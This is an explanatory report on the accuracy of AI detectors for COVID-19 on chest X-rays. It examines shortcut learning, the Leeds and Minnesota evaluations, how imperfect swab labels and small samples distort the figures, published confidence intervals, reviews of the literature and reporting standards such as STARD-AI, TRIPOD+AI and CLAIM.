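To find out what the networks were using, DeGrave and colleagues made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contribute most to the score. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted the markers that show left and right, arrows drawn on images for publication, the edges of the picture, and the outlines of the heart and diaphragm. The team also trained a second kind of network to redraw uninfected patients' X-rays to look like those from the infected group, and the reverse. This network made the lungs hazier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, so the images did contain genuine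 signs of the disease. But it also added and removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders.

The researchers then edited the X-rays by hand. When they swapped the side markers of an infected and an uninfected patient, the networks' estimated odds of COVID-19 rose for the image that received the marker typical of infected patients and fell for the other. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. Moving the collarbones up to the top border of the image also raised the estimated odds, because patients in the two groups had been positioned differently.

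The Allen School (2021), the university's computer science school, announced the journal version as a study of "multiple models recently put forward". In the preprint, the researchers had trained their own networks using the same method as those models. The work is therefore strong evidence against the method, but it does not measure how much any particular product relied on shortcuts.

### Shortcuts that pass an external test

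An external test catches a shortcut only if the shortcut fails at the new hospital, and some shortcuts still work there. DeGrave and colleagues found that a network could recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam on both datasets. Staff usually take bedside X-rays from front to back and ordinary ones from back to front, so in most hospitals the direction is a clue to how ill the patient is. If men, or bedridden patients, are more often infected at both hospitals, a detector can use these clues to score better on an external test without seeing any disease. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from genuine signs of disease. This was partly an inference, since they showed that such clues carry over between datasets but not how much of the remaining performance came from them.

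The breathing tube is a clearer example. Gichoya, Sinha and colleagues (2021), in *Multireader evaluation of radiologist performance for COVID-19 detection*, collected 2,027 X-rays from the emergency departments of four American hospitals, 984 of them from infected patients. Radiologists marked a breathing tube on 246 images, 238 of them from infected patients. A rule that classified images with a tube as infected and all others as uninfected would have been right on 1,273 of the 2,027 images, or 62.8%, compared with 51.5% for classifying every image as uninfected. About 97% of its positive results would have been correct. (Many infected patients had several X-rays, which probably raised the number of tubes.) Hospitals everywhere put severely ill patients on ventilators, so a detector that had learned this rule could do well at many hospitals, but it would be no use for someone who had just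 walked in with a cough. Gichoya and colleagues left the images with tubes out of their analysis.

The same doubt applies to any detector that performs well elsewhere but has not been checked for shortcuts, including the one Masoomi and colleagues tested in Kuwait.

One standard remedy penalizes a network during training whenever its internal features reveal which source an image came from. DeGrave and colleagues point out that this cannot work if all infected patients come from one source and all uninfected patients from another. Any feature that separates the patients then also separates the sources, so the penalty would remove the signs of disease along with the shortcuts. They recommend collecting and processing both groups of images the way the target hospital does. They also suggest training detectors to grade how much disease an X-ray shows, because a patient labeled positive can have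 lungs that look normal.

### Three detectors in Leeds

Harkness, Hall and colleagues (2021) ran the comparison at the start of this section in *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions*. They retrained three influential detectors with public code (COVID-Net, DarkCovidNet and CoroNet) on COVIDx, then the largest and most widely used public collection. COVIDx combines five other collections and labels each image as normal, pneumonia or COVID-19.

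Researchers tested each detector on the COVIDx test images and on two other sets. The first combined 1,096 COVID-19 images from an international database with images from the American collection CheXpert, 997 showing other pneumonia and 998 showing no pneumonia. The second was a random sample from the Leeds hospitals of 611 patients with COVID-19, 299 with another pneumonia and 459 without pneumonia.

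| Detector | Accuracy on COVIDx | Accuracy on the other collections | Accuracy in Leeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DarkCovidNet | 88% | 43% | 45% |
| COVID-Net | 86% | 38% | 44% |
| CoroNet | 88% | 35% | 22% |

A detector that always answered "COVID-19" would have been right for 44.6% of the Leeds images, about as often as the two better detectors, and for 35.5% of the images from the other collections. DarkCovidNet and CoroNet did equally well on COVIDx, so the public test did not reveal that one would be twice as accurate as the other in Leeds.

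Accuracy slightly understates DarkCovidNet's performance here. Its average sensitivity across the three classes in Leeds was 46%, compared with 33% for giving every patient the same answer, so it had learned something. COVID-Net averaged 39% and CoroNet 30%.

CoroNet's figures show how high sensitivity for one class can sit beside very low accuracy. Weighting each class's sensitivity, S, by its share of the Leeds images gives the accuracy,

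0.446 × S(COVID-19) + 0.335 × S(no pneumonia) + 0.218 × S(other pneumonia) = 0.22

and, because the average sensitivity was 30%, the three must add up to 0.90. Both equations hold only if CoroNet recognized about 70% to 80% of the patients with other pneumonia and fewer than one in ten of everybody else. (Rounding in the published figures widens the first range to between 61% and 85%.) It evidently gave most patients the answer "pneumonia". Doing so for all of them would have been right 21.8% of the time.

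COVID-Net's 86% accuracy on the public images is also misleading, because its average sensitivity across the three classes was only 69%. With a gap that large, the detector must have done badly on a class with few images. For example, if it recognized 90% of the images in each of the two larger classes, it recognized only 27% in the smallest.

### Why the Leeds results were so poor

Shortcuts probably explain part of the drop. In COVIDx, almost all the children's X-rays came from patients without COVID-19. Images from one of its COVID-19 sources had disk-shaped markers, and image width varied by source from 299 to 1,024 pixels. The team reviewed 500 saliency maps, which often highlighted bones and soft tissue.

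Harkness and colleagues also noticed that the detectors separated COVID-19 from pneumonia on COVIDx nearly as well as they separated pneumonia from normal lungs. The first task should be much harder, so the result makes more sense if the detectors could distinguish images by source.

COVIDx also had wrong labels. Its pneumonia class took 4,305 images from a competition dataset whose organizers had grouped together everything that showed a "lung opacity". In the original hospital collection, only 264 of those images (6%) were labeled pneumonia. The others had labels such as fluid around the lungs, emphysema or a mass. Some of these patients may also have had pneumonia, since a label such as consolidation describes something that pneumonia often causes, so the true share with pneumonia is probably above 6%. The normal class contained only healthy-looking lungs.

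A detector trained on these labels learns to classify many kinds of lung damage as pneumonia. In Leeds, a patient with fluid around the lungs but no pneumonia belonged in the class without pneumonia, so a detector that had learned the training labels perfectly would have misclassified that patient. This may be why CoroNet predicted pneumonia so often.

Harkness and colleagues argued that the drop was too steep to come only from ordinary differences between hospitals, which seems right. Their experiment does not show how much of the drop came from shortcuts, the labels, or harder patients. That breakdown hardly matters to a hospital thinking of buying such a detector, but it matters to a developer, because correcting the labels would leave the shortcuts in place.

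### Twelve hospitals in Minnesota

Few researchers tested a detector on patients as they arrived. Sun, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *A Prospective Observational Study to Investigate Performance of a Chest X-ray*, did so in 12 Minnesota hospitals. They knew of DeGrave's preprint and tried to keep the network from using shortcuts by giving it only the lungs from each X-ray. The software also set aside about 10% of images, such as side views and badly exposed ones, for a person to check.

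Sun, Peng and colleagues (2026) took most of their training images from their own hospitals, which removes one source of shortcuts. Another remains because the 2,220 COVID-19 images date from March to June 2020 and the 36,288 others from before the pandemic reached the state. The team also added 9,592 public images. According to their *COVID-19 Study Datasets (M Health Fairview, IU, Emory, and public sources)*, the 2,220 COVID-19 images came from only 837 people, but the team used one image per person in several of the test sets.

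| Test images | Infected | Uninfected patients | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public collections | not comparable | from other collections, before the pandemic | above 0.95 |
| Same hospitals, July 2020 | 1,777 of 7,005 | same month | 0.80 |
| Indiana University hospitals | 3,001 of 10,002 | same hospitals, in 2019 | 0.76 |
| Emory University hospitals | 1,001 of 2,002 | same months | 0.72 |
| Live use, January to March 2021 | 258 of 5,335 | same patients, as they came in | 0.70 |

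Sun and colleagues themselves called their result on the public images unrealistic. Isolating the lungs had not prevented the problem. The public COVID-19 images came from Spain and from medical publications, and the others came from two American collections, so contrast and sharpness could have differed inside the lungs as well as around them. The public COVID-19 cases may also have been more severe.

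The choice of patients probably explains the decline in AUC from 0.80 to 0.70. The live system ran only on people whose infection status was unknown or who had tested negative, which excluded the easier cases that a swab had already confirmed. Infected patients who later needed intensive care had a median score of 0.2, compared with 0.1 for other infected patients and 0.0 for uninfected patients. Prevalence cannot explain the decline, because the AUC does not depend on it. The AUC was also 0.70 in a one-week pilot in November 2020, when 20% of the patients were infected.

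The Indiana result may also be inflated, since all the uninfected patients there came from 2019 and all the infected ones from 2020. A change of equipment or procedure between the two years could have helped the detector tell the two groups apart.

Morton (2022), reporting on the journal version in *AI falls short diagnosing COVID-19 in real-world trial*, gives lower AUCs for the two outside systems, 0.72 for Indiana and 0.66 for Emory. Morton also attributes the AUC of 0.96 to the July patients, but that figure almost certainly belongs to the public images, for which the preprint reports an AUC above 0.96.

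Severity also affects comparisons between racial groups. In live use, the AUC was 0.65 for white patients, 0.72 for Black patients and 0.94 for Asian patients, although only about 19 of the infected patients were Asian. Sun and colleagues suggested that the software did better for minority patients because they were more often severely ill. If so, the gap reflects which patients came to hospital, and how ill they were, more than how well the software reads X-rays from different groups.

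### What a precision of 97% meant

Sun and colleagues reported a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.45 in live use, but did not say which group they counted as positive. A reader would naturally assume it was the patients with COVID-19. In that case, the detector would have found about 116 of the 258 infected patients and raised only about four false alarms among 5,077 uninfected people, so a positive result would be almost conclusive.

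The results for the four parts of the period point the other way.

| Period in 2021 | Share of patients not infected | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 11 January | 92.9% | 95% | 44% |
| 12 to 20 January | 95.0% | 97% | 39% |
| 21 January to 1 February | 96.2% | 98% | 45% |
| 2 February to 18 March | 96.5% | 98% | 55% |

Precision for COVID-19 should fall as infections become rarer, unless the detector improves a great deal. Here it rose, staying about two points above the share of uninfected patients throughout, as one would expect if the uninfected had been counted as the positive group. The scores also support this reading. A quarter of uninfected patients scored about 0.1 or more, and the median score for infected patients was also 0.1, so a threshold low enough to catch nearly half of the infected should have caught many of the uninfected too.

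On this reading, the 45% is the specificity and the 97% is the negative predictive value. The detector classed about 2,285 of the 5,077 uninfected patients as negative, along with about 70 of the 258 infected ones. Its sensitivity was therefore about 73% (rounding allows 67% to 78%). Its accuracy was about 46%, whereas calling every patient uninfected would have been 95.2% accurate. Only about 6% of the patients it classed as positive would have been infected, compared with 4.8% of all patients.

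Sun and colleagues wrote that the detector was "typically correct" when it gave a high score. That could be true of scores close to 1, but on this reading it was not true of positive results in general. Sun, Peng and colleagues (2026) report in *Chest Radiograph AI Diagnostic Tool for COVID-19 (M Health Fairview)* that they chose a threshold for each institution that maximized the sum of sensitivity and specificity, a rule that ignores how rare the infection is.

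In the journal version, the team compared the detector with two radiologists on a separate set of 1,638 images. Morton reported that the detector classified 63.5% of them correctly and the radiologists 67.8% and 68.6%. These are probably the same 1,638 images that Gichoya and colleagues had pairs of radiologists read, since the two teams share members and the number matches. If so, 688 of the images came from infected patients, and calling every image negative would have been right 58% of the time.

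The ten radiologists in Gichoya's study found 30% of the infected patients on average and cleared 98% of the others. With the same error rates on the Minnesota X-rays, they would have found about 78 of the 258 infected patients and raised about 112 false alarms, for an accuracy of 94.5%. The detector would have found about 187 infected patients but raised about 2,790 false alarms, for an accuracy of 46%. The accuracy gap between the detector and the radiologists, about five points on the 1,638 images, would have grown to almost 50 in live use, mostly because 95% of the patients there were uninfected.

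## How imperfect swab labels and small samples distort the figures

The Minnesota hospitals counted a patient as infected if RT-PCR had found the virus, as most other studies did. But a swab can miss an infection, and the patient is then counted as uninfected. If the detector correctly finds the disease in that patient's lungs, the result is counted as a false alarm. Even with perfect labels, a test on a few dozen patients can give a figure well above or below the true one by chance.

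### How often a swab misses the virus

A good RT-PCR test detects tiny amounts of viral genetic material in the laboratory, but a patient's result also depends on the quality of the swab and on when it was taken, because the amount of virus in the nose and throat rises and falls during the illness.

Kucirka, Lauer and colleagues (2020), in *Variation in False-Negative Rate*, pooled 1,330 samples from seven early studies. *Insight into the practical performance of RT-PCR testing for SARS-CoV-2* reports on 60 people with symptoms, including three whose infection showed up only on a later antibody test. Binny, Priest and colleagues (2022), in *Sensitivity of RT-PCR tests for SARS-CoV-2 through time*, analysed 3,599 tests on 1,888 people in New Zealand. The table gives the share of infections that a single test found, with 95% confidence intervals.

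| Source | Day symptoms began | Best day |
|---|---|---|
| Kucirka and colleagues | 62% (35 to 82) | 80% (70 to 88), three days later |
| *Insight into the practical performance* | 66% (49 to 79) | 89% (79 to 95), four days later |
| Binny and colleagues | 86% (83 to 89) | 95% (90 to 98), about five days later |

The New Zealand figures are the best available because the country tested travellers on fixed days after arrival, whether or not they felt ill. They may be higher partly because its laboratories counted very faint traces of the virus as positive. They could also be too high because they leave out anyone whose only test was wrongly negative.

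Swabs are much less sensitive before symptoms appear. Binny and colleagues estimated that a swab taken three days after infection detects only 48% of cases. Sensitivity is also lower in late tests. Kucirka and colleagues estimated it at 34% three weeks after exposure, though some of those patients had probably cleared the virus.

Repeating the test helps less than one might expect. *Sensitivity of RT-PCR testing of upper respiratory tract samples for SARS-CoV-2* reports that one swab detected the virus in 82.2% of hospital patients in the Lothian region of Scotland whom doctors judged to have COVID-19, and two swabs detected it in 90.6%. If the second swab had been as likely to detect the virus in patients the first had missed, the total would have been about 97%, so some patients must be harder to detect every time.

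*False-negative results of initial RT-PCR assays for COVID-19* combines 34 studies and estimates that a first test misses 13% of infections on average, with a range of 1.8% to 58% across studies. For a patient with symptoms and one swab in the first week, it is reasonable to assume a sensitivity of 80% to 95%. Sun and colleagues cited a sensitivity of about 70% for the early months of the pandemic.

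### What missed infections do to the detector's figures

Suppose a detector has a true sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and half of 1,000 patients are infected. The swab finds 70% of infections and never gives a false positive, and its errors are independent of the detector's.

| | Infected, swab positive | Infected, swab negative | Not infected, swab negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector positive | 315 | 135 | 50 |
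| Detector negative | 35 | 15 | 450 |
| All | 350 | 150 | 500 |

The investigators can't distinguish the patients in the last two columns. They see 650 patients with a negative swab, of whom the detector cleared 465, so they report a specificity of 71.5%. However, 135 of the 185 apparent false alarms are infections that the swab missed. Apparent sensitivity is still 90% (315 of 350), but apparent accuracy is 78% instead of 90%.

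Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, derived the general formulas. With p for the prevalence, Se and Sp for the detector's true sensitivity and specificity, and Se_ref and Sp_ref for those of the reference standard,

apparent sensitivity = [p × Se_ref × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp_ref) × (1 − Sp)] / [p × Se_ref + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp_ref)]

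apparent specificity = [p × (1 − Se_ref) × (1 − Se) + (1 − p) × Sp_ref × Sp] / [p × (1 − Se_ref) + (1 − p) × Sp_ref]

The denominators are the shares of patients with positive and negative swabs. If the swab gives no false positives, apparent sensitivity equals true sensitivity, but apparent specificity is lower than true specificity. The gap grows with prevalence, because more of the patients with negative swabs are then infected. For the same detector, with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, apparent specificity would be as follows.

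| Infected | Swab finds 70% | Swab finds 80% | Swab finds 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88.8% | 89.2% | 89.8% |
| 20% | 84.4% | 86.2% | 89.0% |
| 50% | 71.5% | 76.7% | 86.2% |
| 80% | 46.4% | 54.4% | 76.7% |

False positives on the swab do the opposite, lowering apparent sensitivity most when infection is rare. *The Diagnostic Performance of Various Clinical Specimens for the Detection of COVID-19* gives RT-PCR on nasal swabs an average sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 96%. At 5% prevalence, those rates would reduce the detector's apparent sensitivity from 90% to 52%. But a specificity of 96% is too low to hold generally. It would produce about 140 false positives among the 3,231 people whom Murphy and colleagues tested in Lesotho and South Africa, though only 168 tested positive. Most researchers assume a specificity close to 100%.

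Researchers who know the swab's error rates can use the formulas in reverse to estimate a model's true accuracy. When Ikenoue and colleagues did this for Ali-M3, its estimated specificity rose from 68.3% to 81.3% and its AUC from 0.797 to 0.865. These corrected figures fit a swab that found about 81% of infections. If the swab found 93%, closer to the New Zealand results, the corrected specificity would be only 72%. It would reach the 99.2% in the developers' datasheet only if the swab had missed about 30% of infections. Even then, sensitivity would remain 80.6%, compared with 98.5% in the datasheet, so swab errors cannot explain the whole drop.

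Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021) tested the correction in simulations in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*. It worked well at moderate prevalence but could give impossible results, such as a sensitivity above 100%, when prevalence was below 10% or above 90%. It also failed when the two tests tended to make the same mistakes.

### When the swab and the scan share their mistakes

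The swab and the detector are likely to miss some of the same COVID-19 patients, since a patient with a mild infection may have both little virus in the nose and clear lungs. In the example of 1,000 patients, the detector finds 450 of the 500 infected patients, so its true sensitivity is 90%. If the 50 it misses are all among the 150 that the swab missed, it finds every patient with a positive swab, and its apparent sensitivity is 100%. If all 50 had positive swabs, its apparent sensitivity is 86%.

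*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* includes a similar example. A test with a true sensitivity of 80% appears to be 96% sensitive when compared with a reference test that finds half of the cases, if the two tests' results have a correlation of 0.4 among the sick.

The timing of the illness can have the opposite effect. Measured against swab results, Ali-M3's sensitivity rose from about 70% just after symptoms began to about 100% by day 10 or 11. By then the swab's sensitivity is past its peak, so a patient may have obvious lung damage but a negative swab, and a correct detection would be counted as a false alarm.

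The problem is worse if the label comes from the image. In Cochrane's review, radiologists found 73% of infections on X-rays. If radiologists with that sensitivity supplied the labels, a detector that matched their labels exactly would have a measured sensitivity and specificity of 100% but would still miss 27% of infected people.

Choosing patients by their images has a similar effect even if a swab supplies the label. *Detection of COVID-19 from Chest X-ray Images Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* used X-rays of 368 patients with positive swabs from a Jordanian hospital. Staff took the X-rays after patients had spent at least three days in hospital, so that the lungs would show abnormalities. Sensitivity measured on such images applies only to patients with visible disease. In the Kuwaiti test, Masoomi and colleagues counted patients as normal only if they had a normal X-ray report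 and no lung disease on record for the next seven days. This excluded uninfected people with scars or old damage, who might have caused false alarms. The exclusion probably helps to explain why the detector misclassified only one of the 172 normal patients as having COVID-19.

The time allowed between the swab and the image also affects the labels. Masoomi and colleagues accepted a positive test within 72 hours of the X-ray, while the Minnesota team accepted one within four weeks. A long window gives doctors time to repeat a swab that missed the virus, but it also means that some people labelled infected caught the virus after the X-ray. If this were true of one in ten patients labelled infected, a detector with a true sensitivity and specificity of 90% would appear to have a sensitivity of 82%.

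### Why a detector cannot beat its own reference standard

When RT-PCR results serve as the labels, RT-PCR's own measured accuracy is 100%, and every disagreement counts against the detector, even when the detector is right. In the example with the swab that detects 70% of infections, a perfect detector would flag all 500 infected patients. The investigators would count the 150 that the swab missed as false alarms, and would report a specificity of 77% and an accuracy of 85%. A detector that reproduced all the swab's mistakes would score 100% on both.

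To show that a detector finds infections the swab misses, researchers need evidence from outside both tests, such as repeated swabs or antibody tests weeks later. Another approach is a latent class model, which treats the true infection status as unknown and estimates each test's error rates from how often the tests agree. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* covers versions that allow for correlated mistakes. Two tests on one group of patients are not enough, because they give three independent counts for five unknowns: the prevalence and the sensitivity and specificity of each test. Three tests give seven counts for seven unknowns, but only if the tests' mistakes are independent.

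Infections missed by swabs do not explain every false alarm. Sun and colleagues considered that explanation for their own detector and thought it unlikely. Even if swabs had missed 30% of infections in their live test, that would have been only about 110 infections, compared with roughly 2,800 false alarms.

### What a confidence interval allows for

If a detector is right about a share s of n patients, the simplest 95% confidence interval is

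s ± 1.96 × √(s × (1 − s) / n)

Four times as many patients make the interval half as wide. The formula breaks down near 0% and 100%, since a detector with no errors would get an interval of zero width. The Wilson interval, which Ikenoue and colleagues used, avoids this. With z = 1.96, its limits are

[s + z²/(2n) ± z × √(s × (1 − s)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Sensitivity is calculated only from the infected patients, and specificity only from the uninfected ones. Suppose a detector is right about 90% of 1,000 patients, 20 of them infected, and finds 18 of the 20. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy is 88% to 92%, but the interval for sensitivity is 70% to 97% because it is based on only 20 patients.

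### The Lombardy study

*Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis* (Castiglioni, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) used the wrong sample size. The study trained ten networks on X-rays from 250 infected and 250 uninfected patients at two hospitals in Lombardy, Italy, and averaged their outputs. The test set was 110 patients who came to one of the hospitals with suspected COVID-19 between 14 and 19 March 2020, just after the training period there. The detector correctly identified 59 of the 74 infected patients and 29 of the 36 uninfected patients. Its accuracy was 80%, compared with 67% for calling everyone infected.

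The last column of this table gives each figure's Wilson interval, based on the patients who determine that figure. The first two rows come from cross-validation, in which the team repeatedly trained on nine tenths of the 500 training patients and checked the result on the remaining tenth.

| Figure | Count | Printed interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, cross-validation | 195 of 250 | 74% to 81% | 72% to 83% |
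| Specificity, cross-validation | 204 of 250 | 78% to 85% | 76% to 86% |
| Sensitivity, test | 59 of 74 | 72% to 86% | 69% to 87% |
| Specificity, test | 29 of 36 | 73% to 87% | 65% to 90% |

The printed intervals match the Wilson formula with n mistakenly set to all 110 test patients, or all 500 in cross-validation. The mistake matters most for specificity in the test, which was measured on only 36 patients. The true false-positive rate could be as high as 35%, rather than the 27% implied by the printed interval. The AUC of 0.81 has the same printed interval as the specificity, 0.73 to 0.87, so the team probably used the formula there too, although an AUC is not a proportion of patients.

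For comparison, the same paper gives a correct interval for one of the two radiologists who read the test X-rays. That radiologist cleared 28 of the 36 uninfected patients, with an interval of 61% to 90%. A result that differs by one patient cannot have a correct interval half as wide.

Swab errors could matter here as well, because two thirds of the test patients were infected. If the swabs detected 90% of infections, about 8 of the 36 "uninfected" patients had the virus. The detector would have flagged six or seven of them, accounting for nearly all of its seven false alarms, and its true specificity would be about 98%. If the swabs detected 95%, its true specificity would be about 88%. In the training data, this hospital's uninfected patients all had at least two negative swabs. If the 36 did too, they probably included fewer hidden infections.

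The second hospital's training data had a different weakness. Its 115 uninfected patients came from early 2019, and the team chose people whose X-ray reports mentioned no lung abnormality. These easy cases may partly explain why the AUC was 0.89 in cross-validation but only 0.81 on the test patients.

### One error in 64 images

Ramadhan, Faza and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and accurate detection of Covid-19-related pneumonia from chest X-ray images*, reported a sensitivity of 100%, a specificity of 96.97% and an accuracy of 98.44% for their detector, CovIDNet. They gave no counts, but the smallest test that fits these percentages has 64 images. A specificity of 96.97% is 32 of 33, and an accuracy of 98.44% is 63 of 64, which leaves 31 infected patients, all detected. Multiples of these numbers, such as 126 of 128, would give the same percentages.

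| Figure | Count | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 31 of 31 | 89% to 100% |
| Specificity | 32 of 33 | 85% to 99% |

A detector that misses 11% of infections on average would still find all 31 in about one of every 37 samples of that size. The range for specificity matters even more in practice. At 5% prevalence, a detector that finds every infection would have a positive predictive value of 26% at a specificity of 85%, and about 90% at 99.5%, the unrounded upper limit.

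It is unclear which kind of error the detector made. Ramadhan and colleagues also reported a precision of 100% for COVID-19 and 97% for the other images. If the one error was a false alarm, precision would be 97% (31 of 32) for COVID-19 and 100% for the others. The reported precisions instead match one missed infection and no false alarms. That would mean 32 infected and 32 uninfected images, which looks more like a deliberate design than 31 and 33. The team may have swapped the rows and columns of the confusion table, or used "precision" to mean the share of each class that the detector recognized. The difference matters because the team had named missing few infections as a main aim.

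The intervals account only for chance variation in the sample. Ramadhan and colleagues took their images from public collections and split them at random into training and test sets, so shortcuts could have raised all three figures.

### How many patients a test needs

Turning the simple formula around gives the number of infected patients needed to measure sensitivity to within d on either side:

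n = 1.96² × s × (1 − s) / d²

For a sensitivity of 90% and a margin of 5 points, n is 139. Estimating a lower sensitivity to the same margin takes more patients. The last two columns give the total to recruit if patients join the study as they arrive.

| Expected sensitivity | Infected patients needed | Total at 50% prevalence | Total at 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 139 | 278 | 2,780 |
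| 80% | 246 | 492 | 4,920 |
| 70% | 323 | 646 | 6,460 |

Studies that recruit these totals would get the required number of infected patients only on average, so about half would end up with too few. To be 95% sure of at least 139 infected patients at 5% prevalence, a study would have to recruit about 3,200 people. The study in Lesotho and South Africa was about that size. Its 168 infected participants were enough to measure a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 points, but measuring a sensitivity of 80% that precisely would have taken more.

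Researchers can save effort by collecting 139 known cases and a similar number of uninfected people. The confidence interval for sensitivity is just as narrow, but people who already have a diagnosis tend to be sicker than those who arrive with a cough, so the estimate may be too high despite its precision.

### Why images do not count as patients

Extra images of the same person add much less information than extra people. If a detector misses an infection on one X-ray because the lungs look normal, it will probably miss it on another from the next day. With m images per patient, and a correlation r between the detector's errors on images of the same patient, the images are worth roughly

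number of images / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent patients. *A novel perceptual two layer image fusion using deep learning* used 87 COVID-19 X-rays from 25 people, about 3.5 each. If r is 0.8, the 87 images are worth about 29 patients. If r is 1, they are worth exactly 25.

Each CT scan produces many images, so counting images overstates the sample size far more than it does with X-rays. *Deep learning-based model for detecting 2019 novel coronavirus pneumonia* describes a detector built and tested on 46,096 CT images from 106 patients. In the test at the same hospital, its accuracy was 98.85% per image and 95.24% per patient. The per-patient figure is consistent with 20 correct out of 21 patients, about a fifth of the 106, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 77% to 99%. If the test had used 5,000 images, treating each one as a separate patient would have given a margin of error of about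 0.3 points for the per-image accuracy.

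## What studies have reported and what the reporting standards require

The Lombardy team reported confidence intervals, although it calculated them from the wrong number of patients. Of the 37 deep-learning papers from 2020 that Roberts and colleagues examined in detail, 23 reported no confidence intervals.

The audit covered papers and preprints from 1 January to 3 October 2020 that described a new machine-learning model for diagnosing COVID-19, or predicting its course, from chest X-rays or CT scans. The reviewers narrowed these down in four steps.

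| Step | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Search results | 2,212 |
| Duplicates removed | 2,150 |
| Relevant title or abstract | 415 |
| Relevant full text | 319 |
| Documented well enough to repeat the work | 61 |

These counts come from the preprint. The journal version, *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, included 62 papers and reached the same conclusion.

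For the last step, Roberts and colleagues chose eight items they considered essential for repeating a deep-learning study from CLAIM, a checklist for AI studies in medical imaging. Of 254 deep-learning papers, 215 failed at least one item and 110 failed three or more. The most common problem, found in 132 papers, was an inadequate description of how the team had chosen its final model. A paper that failed did not necessarily describe a bad detector. The rejected papers included some from *Radiology* and *Cell*, and the reviewers did not count details that appeared only in a team's public code.

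Of the 37 deep-learning papers that passed, 29 had no external test and 26 did not give the demographics of the patients in their training and test sets. Of all 61 papers that passed, 13 reported an external test, but one team had unknowingly trained its model on two collections that were also in its test set.

About 48 of the 61 papers calculated sensitivity and specificity on held-out or external images, but only one of them stated its classification threshold, which was 0.5. Readers of the others cannot tell what balance of missed cases and false alarms the developers chose, or whether they used the test images to choose it.

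The reviewers then rated each paper with PROBAST, a tool for judging whether a study's design is likely to distort its results. It covers the participants, the predictors (the model's inputs), the outcomes (here mostly the diagnosis) and the analysis. They rated 54 of the 61 papers at high risk of bias in at least one of these areas and the other seven as unclear in at least one. The choice of participants was the most common area of high risk, affecting 45 papers. The reviewers concluded that none of the models was of potential clinical use.

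Roberts and colleagues judged the papers without running any of the software, but their verdict is still a fair reason not to buy a detector based on those papers. They counted it as a strength when a test set had similar numbers of infected and uninfected images, and found that only 4 of 32 test sets were both balanced in this way and larger than 1,000 images. A balanced set is an efficient way to measure sensitivity, but the accuracy and predictive values calculated from it apply only where about half the patients are infected.

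### The living review

*Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues, 2020) reviewed prediction models of every kind, including those that used only symptoms or blood tests. Its fourth and final update, from 2022, lists 731 models and tests of existing models. Of these, 125 were diagnostic, including 75 that used images.

In the final update, Wynants and colleagues did not rate the models that detect COVID-19 from chest images, because laboratory tests had become widely available after the summer of 2020. They rated only the 606 models that predicted the course of the disease or the risk to the general population, and judged 545 of these to be at high risk of bias and 29 at low risk.

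Wynants and colleagues last rated scan detectors in the third update of their review, for which the search ended on 1 July 2020, so the 29 models at low risk of bias in 2022 are no evidence that scan detectors had improved. In the third update, they rated 226 of 232 models at high risk of bias and the other six as unclear. Among the image-based models, 73% came from studies that collected data in an inappropriate or unclear way, such as gathering known cases and known non-cases separately. For 52%, readers often could not tell whether a doctor had suspected the uninfected patients of having COVID-19.

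The third update also reports that the share of infected patients ranged from 7% to 71% across diagnostic studies that did not select patients by diagnosis. That range is wide enough to change which of detectors A and B is more accurate.

### What each standard covers

Both groups of reviewers urged authors to follow reporting standards, which are checklists of what a paper should contain. A journal can require authors to complete one, but otherwise the standards are "recommendations and guidance, not requirements" (Collins, 2025, *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction model studies using artificial intelligence*).

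The STARD reporting standard is for studies of any diagnostic test. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) sets out the current list of 30 items. In September 2025, Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues adapted it to AI in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. They consulted more than 240 people and added or modified 18 items.

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items to report for models that estimate a patient's risk of having or developing a condition, and replaces a 2015 version. *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024) updates a March 2020 checklist to 44 items.

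A study of a COVID-19 detector can fall under all of these reporting standards. STARD-AI was published too late for studies from 2020 and 2021 to follow, but STARD 2015 and the original TRIPOD were already in use, and CLAIM was published just as the first detectors appeared.

The table quotes the reporting standards on the points that matter most for interpreting an accuracy figure. "Index test" means the test under study, which here is the AI detector.

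| Point | STARD 2015 | STARD-AI | TRIPOD+AI | CLAIM, 2024 update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Same as STARD-AI | "Definition of and rationale for test positivity cut-offs" | "how the thresholds were identified", only in papers that develop a model | No item |
| Patient flow | Same as STARD-AI | "Flow of participants, using a diagram" | Number of participants with and without the condition; diagram optional | "Include a flowchart or alternative diagram" |
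| Confusion table | Same as STARD-AI | "Cross tabulation of the index test results" by the reference standard | No item | "provide a confusion matrix" |
| Confidence intervals | Same as STARD-AI | "Estimates of diagnostic accuracy and their precision" | "Report model performance estimates with confidence intervals" | "Estimates of diagnostic performance and their precision" |
| Reference standard | Same as STARD-AI | "in sufficient detail to allow replication", with the reason for choosing it | "Clearly define the outcome", with the reason for choosing it | Method, reason for choosing it, and its likely errors |
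| Source of the data | Setting, place and dates | Also whether the data came from routine care, the study itself or an open repository | Sources, separately for development and testing | Sources, including public datasets |

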